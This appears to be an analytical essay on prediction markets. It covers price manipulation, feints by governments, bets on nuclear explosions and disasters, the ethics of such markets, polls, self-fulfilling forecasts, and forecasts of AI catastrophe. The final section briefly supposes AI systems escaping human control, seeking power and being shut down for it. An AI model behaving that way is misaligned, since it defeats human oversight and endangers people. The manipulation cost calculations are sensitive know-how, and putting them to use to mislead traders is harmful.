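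Kalshi avoids the vote by settling contracts itself under its own rulebook, so traders can sue the company, as they did over the Khamenei contract. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* suggests that language models could make the first ruling and leave ambiguous cases to people. A model would have no bet on the outcome, but it would rely on the same reports as everyone else, so an altered map could also lead it to the wrong ruling.

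### How long a false price lasts

A trader can manipulate a price with money alone, without involving a reporter or voter. The usual view is that the effects of such attempts fade quickly. In an early test of this view, the economist Colin Camerer placed bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* reports a much larger experiment, on Manifold, a site with about 10,000 active users whose winnings could go to charity. In each of 817 markets, the researchers randomly chose whether to push the price up by five percentage points, push it down by five or leave it alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60. Other traders pushed the prices back towards their old level, fairly fast in the first week and then more slowly, but the effect was still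 visible after 60 days. A smaller follow-up, in markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

The pushes cost little. Manifold's market maker holds a stock of "yes" and "no" contracts and sets prices so that the two stocks, multiplied together, stay constant. If it holds 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. A trader who spends about 106 units of currency gets 201 "yes" contracts and moves the price to 55%. If the true chance is 50%, those contracts are worth about 100 on average, so the trader loses about 5 on average.

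The proposed explanation for the lasting effect is that traders learn from the price. Someone who thought the chance was 50% and now sees 55% may suspect that another trader knows something, and raise their own estimate instead of betting against the move. This fits the finding that prices were harder to manipulate in markets with more traders, more trading or a matching market on another site, where people could check the odds.

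The largest war contracts have far more traders and money than a typical Manifold market, which should make their prices harder to manipulate. But few other sites publish a probability for a strike next week, so traders have less to check a price against. The experiment also tested only small pushes. The researchers suspect that a very large push would look implausible and fade faster. If so, it would be easier to hide a coming attack by lowering the price a few points than to fake one by raising the price sharply.

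*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates what happens when a rich trader with a mistaken view enters an election market. In each round, the simulated traders get a noisy reading of public opinion and update their estimates. Their stubbornness is the share of the old estimate they keep. Without the noise, a trader who starts 20 points too high and has a stubbornness of 0.3 is 6 points too high after one round and about 2 after two. With a stubbornness of 0.9, the trader is still about 7 points too high after ten rounds.

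The rich trader moved the price roughly in proportion to their share of the market's money multiplied by the size of their mistake. The market usually corrected this quickly, but took longer when the other traders learned slowly or copied the price. A simulation can't show how often real traders behave in these ways. The simulated election is also unlike a secret raid, because its traders receive fresh evidence about the truth in every round, while most traders get none before a raid.

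### Feints and signals between states

Governments have more money than any of these markets and sometimes have good reasons to mislead each other. A government could buy "yes" contracts on its own attack as a threat, or to make others expect an attack it doesn't plan to carry out. It could also buy "no" contracts to hide a real one. No public evidence shows that any government has tried this.

The first section described a contract whose price a buyer could drive from 10 cents to 60 by spending $19,000 on every "yes" share on offer. A government that did this with a contract on a strike it had no plans to carry out would lose at most $19,000, far less than it costs to move an aircraft carrier, and might put the other side's air force on alert for a night. A commander who believes an attack is coming might also strike first, which could start a war.

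The low price makes the bet a poor threat, though. A threat is persuasive when bluffing would hurt the person making it, and no government would feel the loss of $19,000. The purchase is also anonymous, and a government that revealed it had placed the bet would only be adding a trivial stake to a public statement. The bet works better as a feint, which depends on anonymity.

Hiding an attack would cost more, but still not much. To keep the purchases that prosecutors attribute to Van Dyke from raising the price above 7 cents, the US government would have had to sell him the contracts and lose about $404,000.

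Defenders of the markets reply, as in the first section, that traders can profit by correcting a false price. If the strike has a 10% chance, anyone can buy a "no" contract worth 90 cents for 40 cents after the feint. Laboratory experiments that PAM's designers later ran supported this view, but traders in such experiments usually bet on something like the number of balls in an urn and have useful clues about it.

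The only people who know that a feint is a feint work for the government that made it. Other traders see a sudden jump and have to guess whether the buyer is an insider or a decoy. Suppose that three such jumps in ten come from insiders, who are always right, and that the rest are feints, after which the strike still has a 10% chance. The chance of a strike after a jump is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

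Traders would profit by selling at 60 cents, but only until the price fell to 37, so they would have no reason to push it back to 10. If insiders caused more than five in nine of the jumps, the chance of the event would be above 60% and nobody would have a reason to sell.

The reply is therefore sound for questions on which outsiders can find evidence, such as whether two countries will be at war by the end of next year. Even there, Manifold's traders took weeks to undo part of a small push. When the question is whether a strike will happen tonight, outsiders can't tell that the price is false, insiders have sworn to keep quiet, and a feint has to last only until morning. The calculation also shows that insider trading makes feints more convincing. If exchanges kept insiders out, a sudden jump in the price would be weaker evidence of an attack, and other traders would undo more of it.

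News organisations could reduce the effect of most deceptive trades by quoting a weekly average instead of the latest price. A push from 10% to 60% that lasts six hours raises the weekly average by less than two points. However, the average would also be slow to reflect a real warning.

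## Bets on nuclear explosions and unfolding disasters

A bet can offend people even when the bettor can't cause the event, has no secret to leak and doesn't manipulate the price. In the first week of the 2026 war with Iran, Polymarket took down its contracts on a nuclear explosion after an outcry on social media. It had already drawn anger for bets on a missing submersible in 2023 and on the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Very few of the traders could have changed the outcome, so these cases help show what harm the betting itself does.

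### The nuclear contracts

Polymarket had taken bets on a nuclear explosion since at least 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Polymarket Decides Incentivizing a Nuclear Detonation Might Be a Bad Idea*. People traded nearly $700,000 on the 2023 version and more than $1.7 million on one that expired in 2025, according to a summary of CoinDesk's *Polymarket shelves nuclear detonation markets after outcry*. The 2026 version had deadlines of 31 March, 30 June and the end of the year.

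On Tuesday 3 March, three days after the strikes that killed Khamenei, Polymarket posted on X that its market showed a 22% chance of a nuclear detonation that year. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reports that Polymarket had deleted the post and archived the contracts by early Wednesday. A cached copy of the page showed at least $650,000 in trading. Figures from Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trades, add up to about $1.2 million. The 22% came from the smallest of the three contracts, which had 365 traders and $139,000 in trading by Struct's count.

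The 22% was also a poor guide to the danger of nuclear war, because the market counted any nuclear explosion on Earth or in space, including a test or an accident. In May, the price was 2% on Manifold's *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026*, a play-money question limited to deliberate attacks. If 2% had also been right in March, tests and accidents would have accounted for about 20 of the 22 percentage points. This comparison is rough because the news had changed by May. Even so, someone who read Polymarket's post in the first week of a war would probably have thought it was about an attack.

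The journalist David Sirota wrote that the contract "would monetize a nuclear attack". Probably nobody would start a nuclear war for a share of $139,000. But an official who helps choose the date of a nuclear test could profit by moving it, like the officials who can choose whether to sign an order on Friday or the following Monday.

Polymarket gave no public reason for removing the detonation market, according to Holistic News' *Betting on the Apocalypse*. When it removed a market on US pilots shot down over Iran a month later, it said that "it should not have been posted" (Rogelberg (2026), *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran*). Polymarket also did not consistently exclude nuclear subjects. In June, Struct still listed a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would test a nuclear weapon by the end of the month, with $4.6 million in trading. 404 Media's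 *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* points out that many older bets are still on the site, while the detonation market has vanished. The most likely explanation is that the company was responding to the anger.

In comments quoted by Daily Dot, Polymarket defended its war markets in general, saying that they give "accurate, unbiased forecasts" and are especially valuable in a crisis. It said that people affected by the attacks had dozens of questions that television and X couldn't answer. The prediction-market analyst Dustin Gouker thought that letting people speculate on a nuclear attack was terrible enough to outweigh any slight benefit from knowing the odds. That benefit could be substantial, since few probabilities matter more to governments. But the public lost very little in this case, because the contract covered tests as well as attacks and Manifold's traders kept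 forecasting attacks alone.

### The Titan and the Los Angeles fires

The submersible Titan disappeared on 18 June 2023 while taking five people to the wreck of the Titanic. Three days later, with ships still searching, Polymarket opened a contract on whether anyone would find it by 23 June. According to Struct, a "yes" paid if searchers located the cabin, whether or not they rescued anybody, but finding other pieces of the vessel would not count. People had bet more than $300,000 before searchers found debris on 22 June, according to Mother Jones' *Meet the Internet Gamblers Who Won Big Betting on the Submarine's Fate*. Trading eventually reached about $2 million, and the settlement went to UMA's dispute process.

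Polymarket told Gizmodo that the families could have used the market to get a "real-time, unbiased probability" that searchers would recover the Titan. It had advertised a 15% chance that they would find the vessel by Friday. But the families presumably wanted to know whether their relatives were alive, and under the market's terms the vessel counted as "found" even if everyone aboard was dead. Most traders also lacked the best evidence. The US Navy had detected a sound consistent with an implosion on the day the Titan vanished and had told the commander of the search, but the public learned of it only after searchers found the debris.

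The fires around Los Angeles began on 7 January 2025. Two days later, when at least five people had died and more than 100,000 had been told to leave their homes, Polymarket had about 20 questions open about the fires, according to Rogelberg (2025). Buckrail's *Fire survivors say using prediction markets to gamble on wildfire* reports that Polymarket's own "markets team" wrote the questions. People bet on how many acres would burn and which places the flames would reach. One contract, which paid out if firefighters had contained at least half of the Palisades fire by the end of the month, drew 161 traders and $158,000, according to Struct. Aeon reports that bets on the fires and their political fallout had passed $1.2 million by mid-January, and quotes a user joking that so much trading had caused another fire.

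The fires killed 31 people directly and destroyed more than 16,000 structures, according to High Country News. Seven US senators later asked the platforms to stop offering wildfire markets (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Senators Urge Halt to Wildfire Betting Markets*).

Traders could not have changed the Titan's fate, but they could start a fire. Experts who spoke to Paddison of CNN fear that the bets will encourage arson. Starting a fire in dry, windy weather takes little more than a match, so the main deterrent in the incentive condition is the risk of prison. Nobody could have won much more than $100,000 on the containment contract, and lighting another fire elsewhere would not necessarily have delayed containment of the first. A large contract on whether a fire will break out in a named county next month would be far more dangerous.

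### What is left without a plot or a leak

Suppose that no trader can touch the event and nobody has a secret. Critics still make at least three complaints, which need different evidence.

One objection is that the bets disrespect the victims. The philosopher Kenneth Boyd makes a Kantian case in *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?* (2026) that they disregard human life. Kant held that people should never treat one another merely as a means, and someone who bets for fun on whether five strangers will suffocate seems to be doing that. If so, the bet is wrong even if the families never hear about it. Families usually do hear, though, and Buckrail reports that survivors of the Los Angeles fires called the bets "morally reprehensible".

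This complaint applies more strongly to some bets than others. People who bet that firefighters would contain the Palisades fire by the end of January wanted the same thing as the people whose houses were in its path, while those who bet on a higher number of acres burned stood to gain from the homeowners' losses. But each bet needs someone to take the other side, so an exchange can't offer the decent bet without the other.

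Another complaint is that the public will get used to catastrophe. Chad Lee-Stronach, a philosopher who studies risk, told Northeastern University that betting on things changes people's attitudes to them. As evidence, the writer Joan Westenberg says in *Why prediction markets are a sure sign* that an argument about a state profiting from a rival leader's murder was enough to end PAM in 2003 but is "background noise" in 2026.

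The record only partly supports Westenberg. People traded nuclear contracts for more than two years before the outcry, but once the contract got attention it lasted less than a day, and most Americans tell pollsters they oppose bets on US military action. Exchanges list more of these bets than in 2003 mainly because the law and the technology changed, which could happen without the public caring any less.

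The third complaint, that a published number spreads fear or fatalism, applies equally to unpaid forecasts. Most people who see a price never trade. Polymarket told Reuters that more than 90% of visits to its site are only to look. A frightening number can help people who can act on it, such as a family deciding whether to leave a canyon before the roads jam. A family can do very little about a 22% chance of a nuclear explosion somewhere on Earth, and if they misread it as the chance of a nuclear war, they may be badly frightened for nothing. The careless post caused as much of the harm here as the market did.

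### The argument about repugnance

The economist Alvin Roth has studied many kinds of trade that people find repugnant, of which selling kidneys is the standard example. In *What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?*, Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig (2021) asked 1,554 people to judge 51 transactions.

Roth argues that disgust limits what markets can do, whether or not economists think it is reasonable. People will also give something up to express it. A lecture in the archive of the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings describes officials in the Philippines destroying seized elephant tusks. They could have sold the ivory to lower its price and make poaching less profitable, but they wanted to show disapproval of the trade.

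Money often turns an acceptable act into a repugnant one. Most countries let people donate a kidney but not sell one. Roth helped design exchanges in which a patient whose willing donor is a poor match swaps donors with another patient in the same position. These exchanges provide much of the benefit of a market without anyone selling an organ. Unpaid forecasting does something similar for disasters, since volunteers can estimate how far a fire will spread without winning money if it reaches a suburb.

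The legal scholar Péter Cserne distinguishes three ways for economists to respond to repugnance: work around it (as kidney exchanges do), look for a good reason behind it, or explain it away as sentiment. Some history supports explaining it away. Cserne notes that 150 years ago people considered life insurance immoral speculation, and many jurisdictions banned it. But people have also come to condemn trades they once accepted, above all slavery, so changes in what disgusts people don't show that today's disgust is mistaken.

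In *A Moral Analysis of Effective Prediction Markets on Terrorism*, the philosophers Weijers and Richardson (2014) assume that the markets work and ask what would still be wrong with them. Among other things, they consider whether the markets desensitise people or damage traders' characters. For example, a trader who holds "yes" contracts has a reason to hope for an attack, even if the trader would never carry one out. Weijers and Richardson conclude that these objections show only that the markets cause offence and perhaps mild, fleeting harm.

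That conclusion is plausible for a market that helps stop attacks. People who are disgusted by such a market may wrongly assume that it celebrates terrorism, when its purpose is to prevent it. The defence is much weaker for Polymarket's disaster contracts. Nobody has shown that the fire bets helped firefighters or residents, and with little benefit to outweigh it, even mild harm to thousands of bereaved or homeless people counts against them. A government that wanted to use a market on fire risk to decide where to place its crews could make a far better case.

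### Insurance, hedging and entertainment

Insurers and actuaries routinely price the risk of death, and investors buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest unless a disaster such as a major hurricane strikes. It seems inconsistent to accept these practices but condemn someone who bets $20 on a wildfire.

Some bets on disasters differ from insurance in who gains. A life insurer loses money when a customer dies, and a holder of catastrophe bonds loses money when the hurricane comes. Both would rather the disaster didn't happen, and their losses pay people who need the money. A stranger who buys "yes" on a fire reaching a suburb gains from the disaster and has no loss to cover. A homeowner there who buys the same contract is insuring her house, and the seller is acting as her insurer. An exchange could therefore preserve hedging and much of the decency of insurance by letting anyone bet against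 a disaster but applying the 1774 rule on insurable interest to people who bet that it will happen. This would make the price somewhat less accurate.

The fire contracts of 2025 would not have worked as insurance even if every bettor had owned a house that burned. Aeon puts the property and capital losses at $76 billion to $131 billion, so the $1.2 million in bets comes to less than two cents for every thousand dollars lost.

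Betting on a disaster for entertainment isn't wrong in itself, since people also read about disasters and watch films about them partly for entertainment. But entertainment is a weaker reason than hedging to ask victims to put up with an insult. People can buy the same contract for either purpose, and the exchange usually doesn't know which one a buyer has in mind.

### What Americans told pollsters

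Three polls in 2026 asked Americans about bets on topics that included war. Ipsos ran one for Reuters (Prentice and Lange, 2026, *Most Americans oppose betting on elections, government events, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*), Data for Progress ran another (FiftyPlusOne, *How Americans feel about prediction markets*), and the third was for Navigator Research (Harty and Cousens, 2026, *Americans Oppose Unfair Prediction Markets Usage, Even if Few Are Following It*).

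| Poll | Sample | Bets in the question | Against the bets | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, 13–15 March | Likely voters | Government actions, from politicians' speeches to a US military strike | 59% | 28% |
| Navigator, 2–6 April | 1,000 registered voters | Government actions such as war and laws | 49% | 28% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October | 4,506 adults | US military actions | 65% | 8% |

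Opposition outweighs support in all three polls, but its size depends on the question. Navigator asked whether Congress should ban everyone from betting on government actions, which is a stronger step than disapproving of such bets. Two of the questions also combine war with speeches or laws, so respondents who object only to bets on war could not say so. Reuters asked about military action separately and found the least support.

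Many of these opinions are probably not firm. In the poll reported in Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 4.20.26* (2026), 71% had recently heard little or nothing about prediction markets, and 52% thought the markets should be legal in some form. The legality question described them as places to bet on sports, elections, economic indicators "and other issues". Fewer people might have agreed if the description had mentioned missile strikes.

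A fourth poll, by the British firm Public First, found that a majority wanted bets on war and terrorism to be illegal, according to a repost of Politico's *Americans draw a new line in the betting bonanza* (2026). Only 24% wanted weather contracts to be illegal, and 46% thought they should be legal (Blockport's *Americans Oppose Election Prediction Markets, Poll Finds*). But someone who accepts a bet on the temperature in Dallas may object to one on a burning suburb, and none of these published results distinguishes between the two.

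The polls don't measure an effect on public morale either. They record what people would allow, and someone can oppose a bet without being harmed by it. Researchers could come closer with an experiment in which they show people news of a real disaster, give a random half of them the betting odds as well, and later compare how upset the two groups were and how much they gave to a relief fund. Until somebody does this, the claim that such markets harden the public is a reasonable worry without direct evidence.

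### When the price changes the event

A published probability can also do harm, or good, by changing what happens. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) explains why a price may do this more than a private opinion. A focal point, in the economist Thomas Schelling's sense, is an obvious choice that lets people coordinate without talking to each other. Thousands of people may privately suspect that a candidate will lose, but each hesitates to act alone. Once every news site shows a price of 20 cents, each knows the others have seen it too.

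In the simplest model, the outcome depends only on underlying causes. Nechepurenko adds the price itself as a cause, and counts a price as socially consequential if

|∂O/∂p| × σ > δ

where ∂O/∂p is how much the outcome O changes when the price p changes, σ is how much the price moves about, and δ is the smallest effect worth counting. The effect should be strongest when a price is public and credible, when its moves last, and when people are trying to guess what others will do.

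Nechepurenko multiplies three measures to predict which price moves people will act on. They are persistence, how one-sided the trading was, and how widely it was spread among traders. Persistence is above 1 if a price keeps moving in the same direction and below 1 if it tends to reverse. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the price of a Trump victory jumped 11 points, but only two points of that gain remained four hours later. That move scores about 0.15. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, the price again rose 11 points and stayed there, which scores about 0.68.

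These scores are predictions of influence. Nechepurenko had no direct figure for how widely the trading was spread, so he assumed a moderate one for each event. Another weakness is that one-sided buying raises the score, even though Nechepurenko says it can be a sign of manipulation in a thin market. A manipulator who split the purchases among many accounts would produce a high score.

Elections are the usual example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worry that voters will stay home if their candidate's odds look hopeless, and that a large bet could make someone the front-runner. Nechepurenko finds the evidence stronger for donors, officials and journalists than for ordinary voters. It is easier to see how a forecast could fulfill itself in a disaster.

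Suppose a hurricane is approaching a town with 10,000 drivers. Its petrol stations hold enough for 4,000 full tanks before the next delivery, and 1,000 drivers would fill up anyway. The other 9,000 are watching a contract on whether the stations will run dry, and the share of them who rush out to fill up equals its price. At 10 cents, 900 rush out, the stations sell 1,900 tanks and there is plenty left. At 40 cents, 3,600 rush out, which makes 4,600 buyers, and the stations run dry. The tipping point is where

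1,000 + 9,000p = 4,000, so p = 1/3

A trader who holds "yes" contracts can therefore cause the shortage just by pushing the price above 33 cents. If a trader manipulates the price of an air strike contract to mislead people, somebody who knows the truth can profit by pushing it back, but nobody can do that here because the manipulated price has caused the shortage.

A **self-defeating** forecast instead makes the outcome it predicts less likely. Suppose a flood threatens a valley. If everyone stays, the chance that somebody dies is 80%, and it falls in proportion to the share of residents who leave. Suppose also that this share equals the published chance of a death. If officials publish 80%, then 80% of residents leave and the chance of a death falls to 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Usually nobody will die, and the forecast will look wrong even though publishing it reduced the risk.

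Traders who understand this will not pay 80 cents for a contract on a death. They will settle on the price that remains correct after people have reacted to it:

p = 0.8 × (1 − p), which gives p = 0.8/1.8, or about 44 cents

At that price 44% of the residents leave, and the chance of a death is 44%. The market is more accurate than the officials but leaves people in much greater danger, because traders profit by correctly predicting what will happen after the warning, while residents need to know what will happen if they ignore it.

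The officials could instead say there is an 80% chance of a death if everyone stays. That would be correct and useful however many people left. A market could price that chance only with a conditional contract like those planned for PAM, and traders would have little reason to buy a contract that is almost always refunded.

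## Markets and forecasts on an AI catastrophe

Unlike bets on the Los Angeles fires, a bet that AI will kill everyone could never pay its winners, so a market can't price the risk that worries some AI researchers most. Forecasters still publish estimates of it, mostly without staking money, and traders bet on smaller AI disasters, where winners could still collect.

### What the sites ask

Metaculus hosts several questions about extinction. In will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), the five years begin when somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can. Another question is whether AI will cut the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

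Manifold's play-money traders also forecast smaller disasters. The market *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* requires only that an official report or a major news organisation blame AI. *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident* requires AI to be the direct cause of a single accident that kills at least 500 people before 2028.

In October 2026, Polymarket traders were betting real money on whether Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would pause AI training that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Kalshi is unlikely to list a market on an AI catastrophe's death toll, because it regards contracts that settle directly on a death as illegal.

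| Site | Event | Chance | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 2% | October 2025 |
| Metaculus | AI cuts the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | October 2025 |
| Manifold | 1,000 or more deaths blamed on AI by the end of 2035 | 73% | February 2026 |
| Manifold | AI directly causes an accident that kills 500 before 2028 | 21% | December 2025 |
| 24/7 Wall St., citing Polymarket | Anthropic pauses AI training by the end of October 2026 | 40% | 10 October 2026 |

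The two Manifold figures are closer than they look, because a 21% chance over about two years becomes about 68% over ten if the danger stays constant. But only six people had traded on the 73% question, and its definition of loss of life includes suicide. A report attributing 1,000 suicides to chatbots might settle it even if no AI had escaped human control.

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) splits the risk into steps. It defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years, as *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains. Forecasters gave a 33% chance of a catastrophe this century and a 30% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened. They also gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, a figure that Metaculus still showed in June 2026. Multiplying these gives about a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe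 and a 3% chance of one that kills nearly everybody. These results are rough because the estimates come from different years.

### What experts estimate

In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, the median probability given for an extinction-level event was 5%, and a tenth of respondents gave 25% or more, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). The survey's standard question, quoted by Manifold (2024), covers "extremely bad" outcomes and gives extinction as an example, so the 5% also includes other outcomes. In February 2026, 59 prominent people in AI safety gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think the risk is high are more likely to work on AI safety, so this group would probably give higher numbers than the surveyed experts even if both had seen the same evidence.

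In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. The median estimate was 2.1% among superforecasters and 12% among AI specialists. The superforecasters' estimate for human extinction caused by AI was 0.38%.

Superforecasters have the better record on geopolitics, but not on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores for 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, Hypermind's superforecasters by the widest margin. This is a reason to discount superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe risk somewhat, though someone can misjudge how fast AI will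 improve and still be right about how dangerous it is.

How a site summarises its forecasts also matters. In October 2024, Metaculus' question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had 70 forecasters, with a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. If half of them were at 1% or below, the other half must have averaged at least 25%. Neither figure alone shows this split, and hardly any forecasters held a view close to the mean.

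### Why an extinction contract can't work

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI has killed everyone within ten years. One trader puts the chance at 20% and another at 1%. Neither should pay anything for a "yes", because the buyer will be dead in the only case where it pays. Both would gladly hold a "no", which pays whenever they are alive to spend the money. The price of a "yes" should therefore stay near zero whichever trader is right.

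Interest rates can keep the "yes" price of a long-term catastrophe market too high. A "no" share bought at 70 cents earns 30 cents over ten years if there is no catastrophe, or about 3.6% a year. If savings accounts pay 4% and the exchange pays no interest, traders would earn more by leaving their money in savings. A campaigner who wanted an alarming headline could then push the "yes" price to 30 cents, and no trader would have a financial reason to push it back.

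The problem also affects contracts on disasters that most people would survive. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* uses a toy model to show how prices become biased when traders don't care about money in some outcomes. The equation is the same as for Kalshi's last-price clause, p = a/(1 − d), where a is the chance that the contract pays while the trader is alive and d is the chance that the trader is dead. If AI has a 30% chance of killing at least 1,000 people without ending humanity and a 10% chance of killing everyone, the true chance of at least 1,000 deaths is 40%, but traders will pay only 0.30/0.90, or 33 cents.

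*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* points out that people who exaggerate the danger of a catastrophe can expect to lose money steadily in prediction markets, while people who underrate it lose nothing until the catastrophe happens.

Unpaid forecasts avoid some of this, but someone who wanted only a good score would still answer 0%, because Metaculus can't score anybody after an extinction. According to a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus encourages forecasters to give their true beliefs on such questions, which relies on honesty instead of the incentives a market would use. Another difficulty is that many Metaculus questions on AI won't settle until 2100. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that paying forecasters after the event can give them a reason to misreport if they care less about distant rewards, and finds strong evidence from a real tournament that forecasters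 respond to such incentives.

### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can bet on extinction if the optimist pays at the start. The pessimist can spend the money while there is still time, and repays a larger sum if the world survives.

Suppose the optimist hands over $100 and both could otherwise earn or borrow at 4% a year. After ten years $100 would have grown to $148. A pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at 20% expects to repay only 80% of the time, so any repayment R is acceptable as long as

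0.8 × R < 148, which means R < $185

An optimist who puts the chance at 1% accepts the bet if

0.99 × R > 148, which means R > $149.50

They can agree on any sum in between. If many people made such bets and settled on $167, the implied chance of extinction would be 1 − 148/167, or about 11%.

Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan (2017) paid $100 and will get back $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned" AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. He described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by then anyway. Yudkowsky said he wanted to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record by getting him to bet on survival, and warned against treating the bet as a strong forecast.

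Vasco Grilo, who doubts the danger, made a larger bet in June 2024 with Greg Colbourn, who thought humanity had only about an even chance of surviving. Under the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or an heir is alive at the end of 2027, Grilo or a charity is due €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028.

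These terms are very weak evidence of either man's beliefs. Grilo calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the repayment, so his acceptance implies only that he put the combined chance of extinction and default below 40%. Colbourn could borrow elsewhere at about 10% a year, so a €10,000 loan would have grown to about €14,200 by the time repayment was due. The bet therefore made financial sense for him if he put the chance of extinction above roughly 29%, or somewhat more after inflation. He said his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger, so he might have accepted worse terms.

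The larger weakness is that the pessimist may default. A borrower with a 2% chance of defaulting each year has an 18% chance of doing so within ten years, which is about the same as the chance of extinction the pessimist assigns. In the $100 example, an optimist who thinks there is a 20% chance that the pessimist won't repay needs a repayment of at least $187, so no deal is possible. Collateral would help, but a pessimist who locks up $185 to receive $100 has no extra money to spend before a catastrophe. One person who discussed Grilo's bet had heard, second-hand from a lawyer, that a court wouldn't enforce such a contract against a house.

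There are also too few bettors. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he would pay $250 now and receive $500 in 2030, with Colbourn again as the pessimist. Nobody else had asked Caplan for the terms he gave Yudkowsky in 2017. Because the money doubles in under four years, Colbourn pays about 20% a year after inflation, compared with 5.5% in the original bet, but the rate one borrower accepts doesn't measure what pessimists in general believe.

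### Warning events and conditional markets

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* suggests betting on near misses instead of the catastrophe itself, such as wars between nuclear powers or the rate of biotech accidents. These events leave survivors and happen often enough that people who underrate the danger lose money. For AI, the equivalents are contracts on serious incidents or dangerous abilities. *Save 2050* (2026) similarly proposes scoring long-range predictions at intervals against intermediate indicators.

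Such contracts measure the warning well but provide little information about the chance of extinction. In a later project, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about the danger and looked for questions that would narrow their disagreement by 2030. The median pair was 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe. Settling one of the best questions would narrow that gap by about 1.2 points, so even a perfect forecast of that event would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

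Warning contracts may not attract traders either. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* found little interest in health and climate questions, which are similarly slow and technical. Kalshi's weekly COVID questions averaged $8,000 in trading. One on whether Germany's cases would pass 35,000 stood at 3% a week before Omicron arrived, and it settled "yes".

Questions about AI are harder to word than questions about a virus, because people disagree about what counts as a cause. In comments on Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives*, one trader asked about an accident in which people had failed to check on the AI as their contract required. The question's author planned to cancel the bets for any year with only borderline incidents, and most incidents will probably be borderline.

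A conditional market could link warnings to extinction by estimating how likely extinction is if a particular event happens first. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* estimates the chance that AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive before 2100. In May 2026 it gave 66% if there was an AI catastrophe before 2050 and the response was insufficient, and 4% if the response was adequate. Only two people had traded, and anyone who bets on extinction is unlikely to be alive to collect.

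Like PAM's conditional prices, these numbers are easy to mistake for advice. The estimated chance of a catastrophe was 45% if somebody shut down an AI system before 2050 for seeking power and 13% if nobody did, presumably because a shutdown would be evidence that power-seeking systems existed.

In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson proposed trading something that stays valuable until just before a catastrophe. He imagined a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with food and people who could rebuild. Speculators would trade tickets to stay there on a given date, including tickets valid only after some event, such as a diplomatic break between the United States and Russia. They would also trade tickets to an ordinary resort nearby. A rise in the price of refuge tickets relative to resort tickets would suggest that the event made disaster more likely. Hanson explains that the comparison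 cancels out changes in interest rates and general wealth.

The tickets measure only the risk of disasters that a shelter protects against, which might include a pandemic but perhaps not a hostile AI that could find the mine. *Bets on an Extreme Future* adds that holders need time to reach the shelter and that somebody must still honour the tickets.

### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. Investors would put money in a fund, an AI company would pay them yearly interest, and the fund would pay for damage if a defined disaster happened. A company with better safety practices would pay less. The company would pay 10 to 14% of the fund each year, assuming an expected annual loss of 2% plus four to six times that amount to compensate investors for uncertainty. Five companies paying a combined $50 million a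 year could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million.

The bond's interest rate reflects both the danger and investors' nervousness about it. A rate of 12% could combine an expected loss of 2% with an extra charge of 10%, or an expected loss of 4% with an extra charge of 8%. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds, this would signal a higher risk than regulators had assumed. It might, but investors could also avoid the bonds because they didn't understand when the fund would pay.

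The bonds also fall far short of covering the worst outcomes. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage, 250 times the larger fund. Lawfare points out that no AI company could pay for a disaster on that scale, so a company's own losses, and any insurance premium based on them, leave out most of the harm. Like traders, investors would ignore the risk of extinction because losing the bond wouldn't matter to them if it happened.

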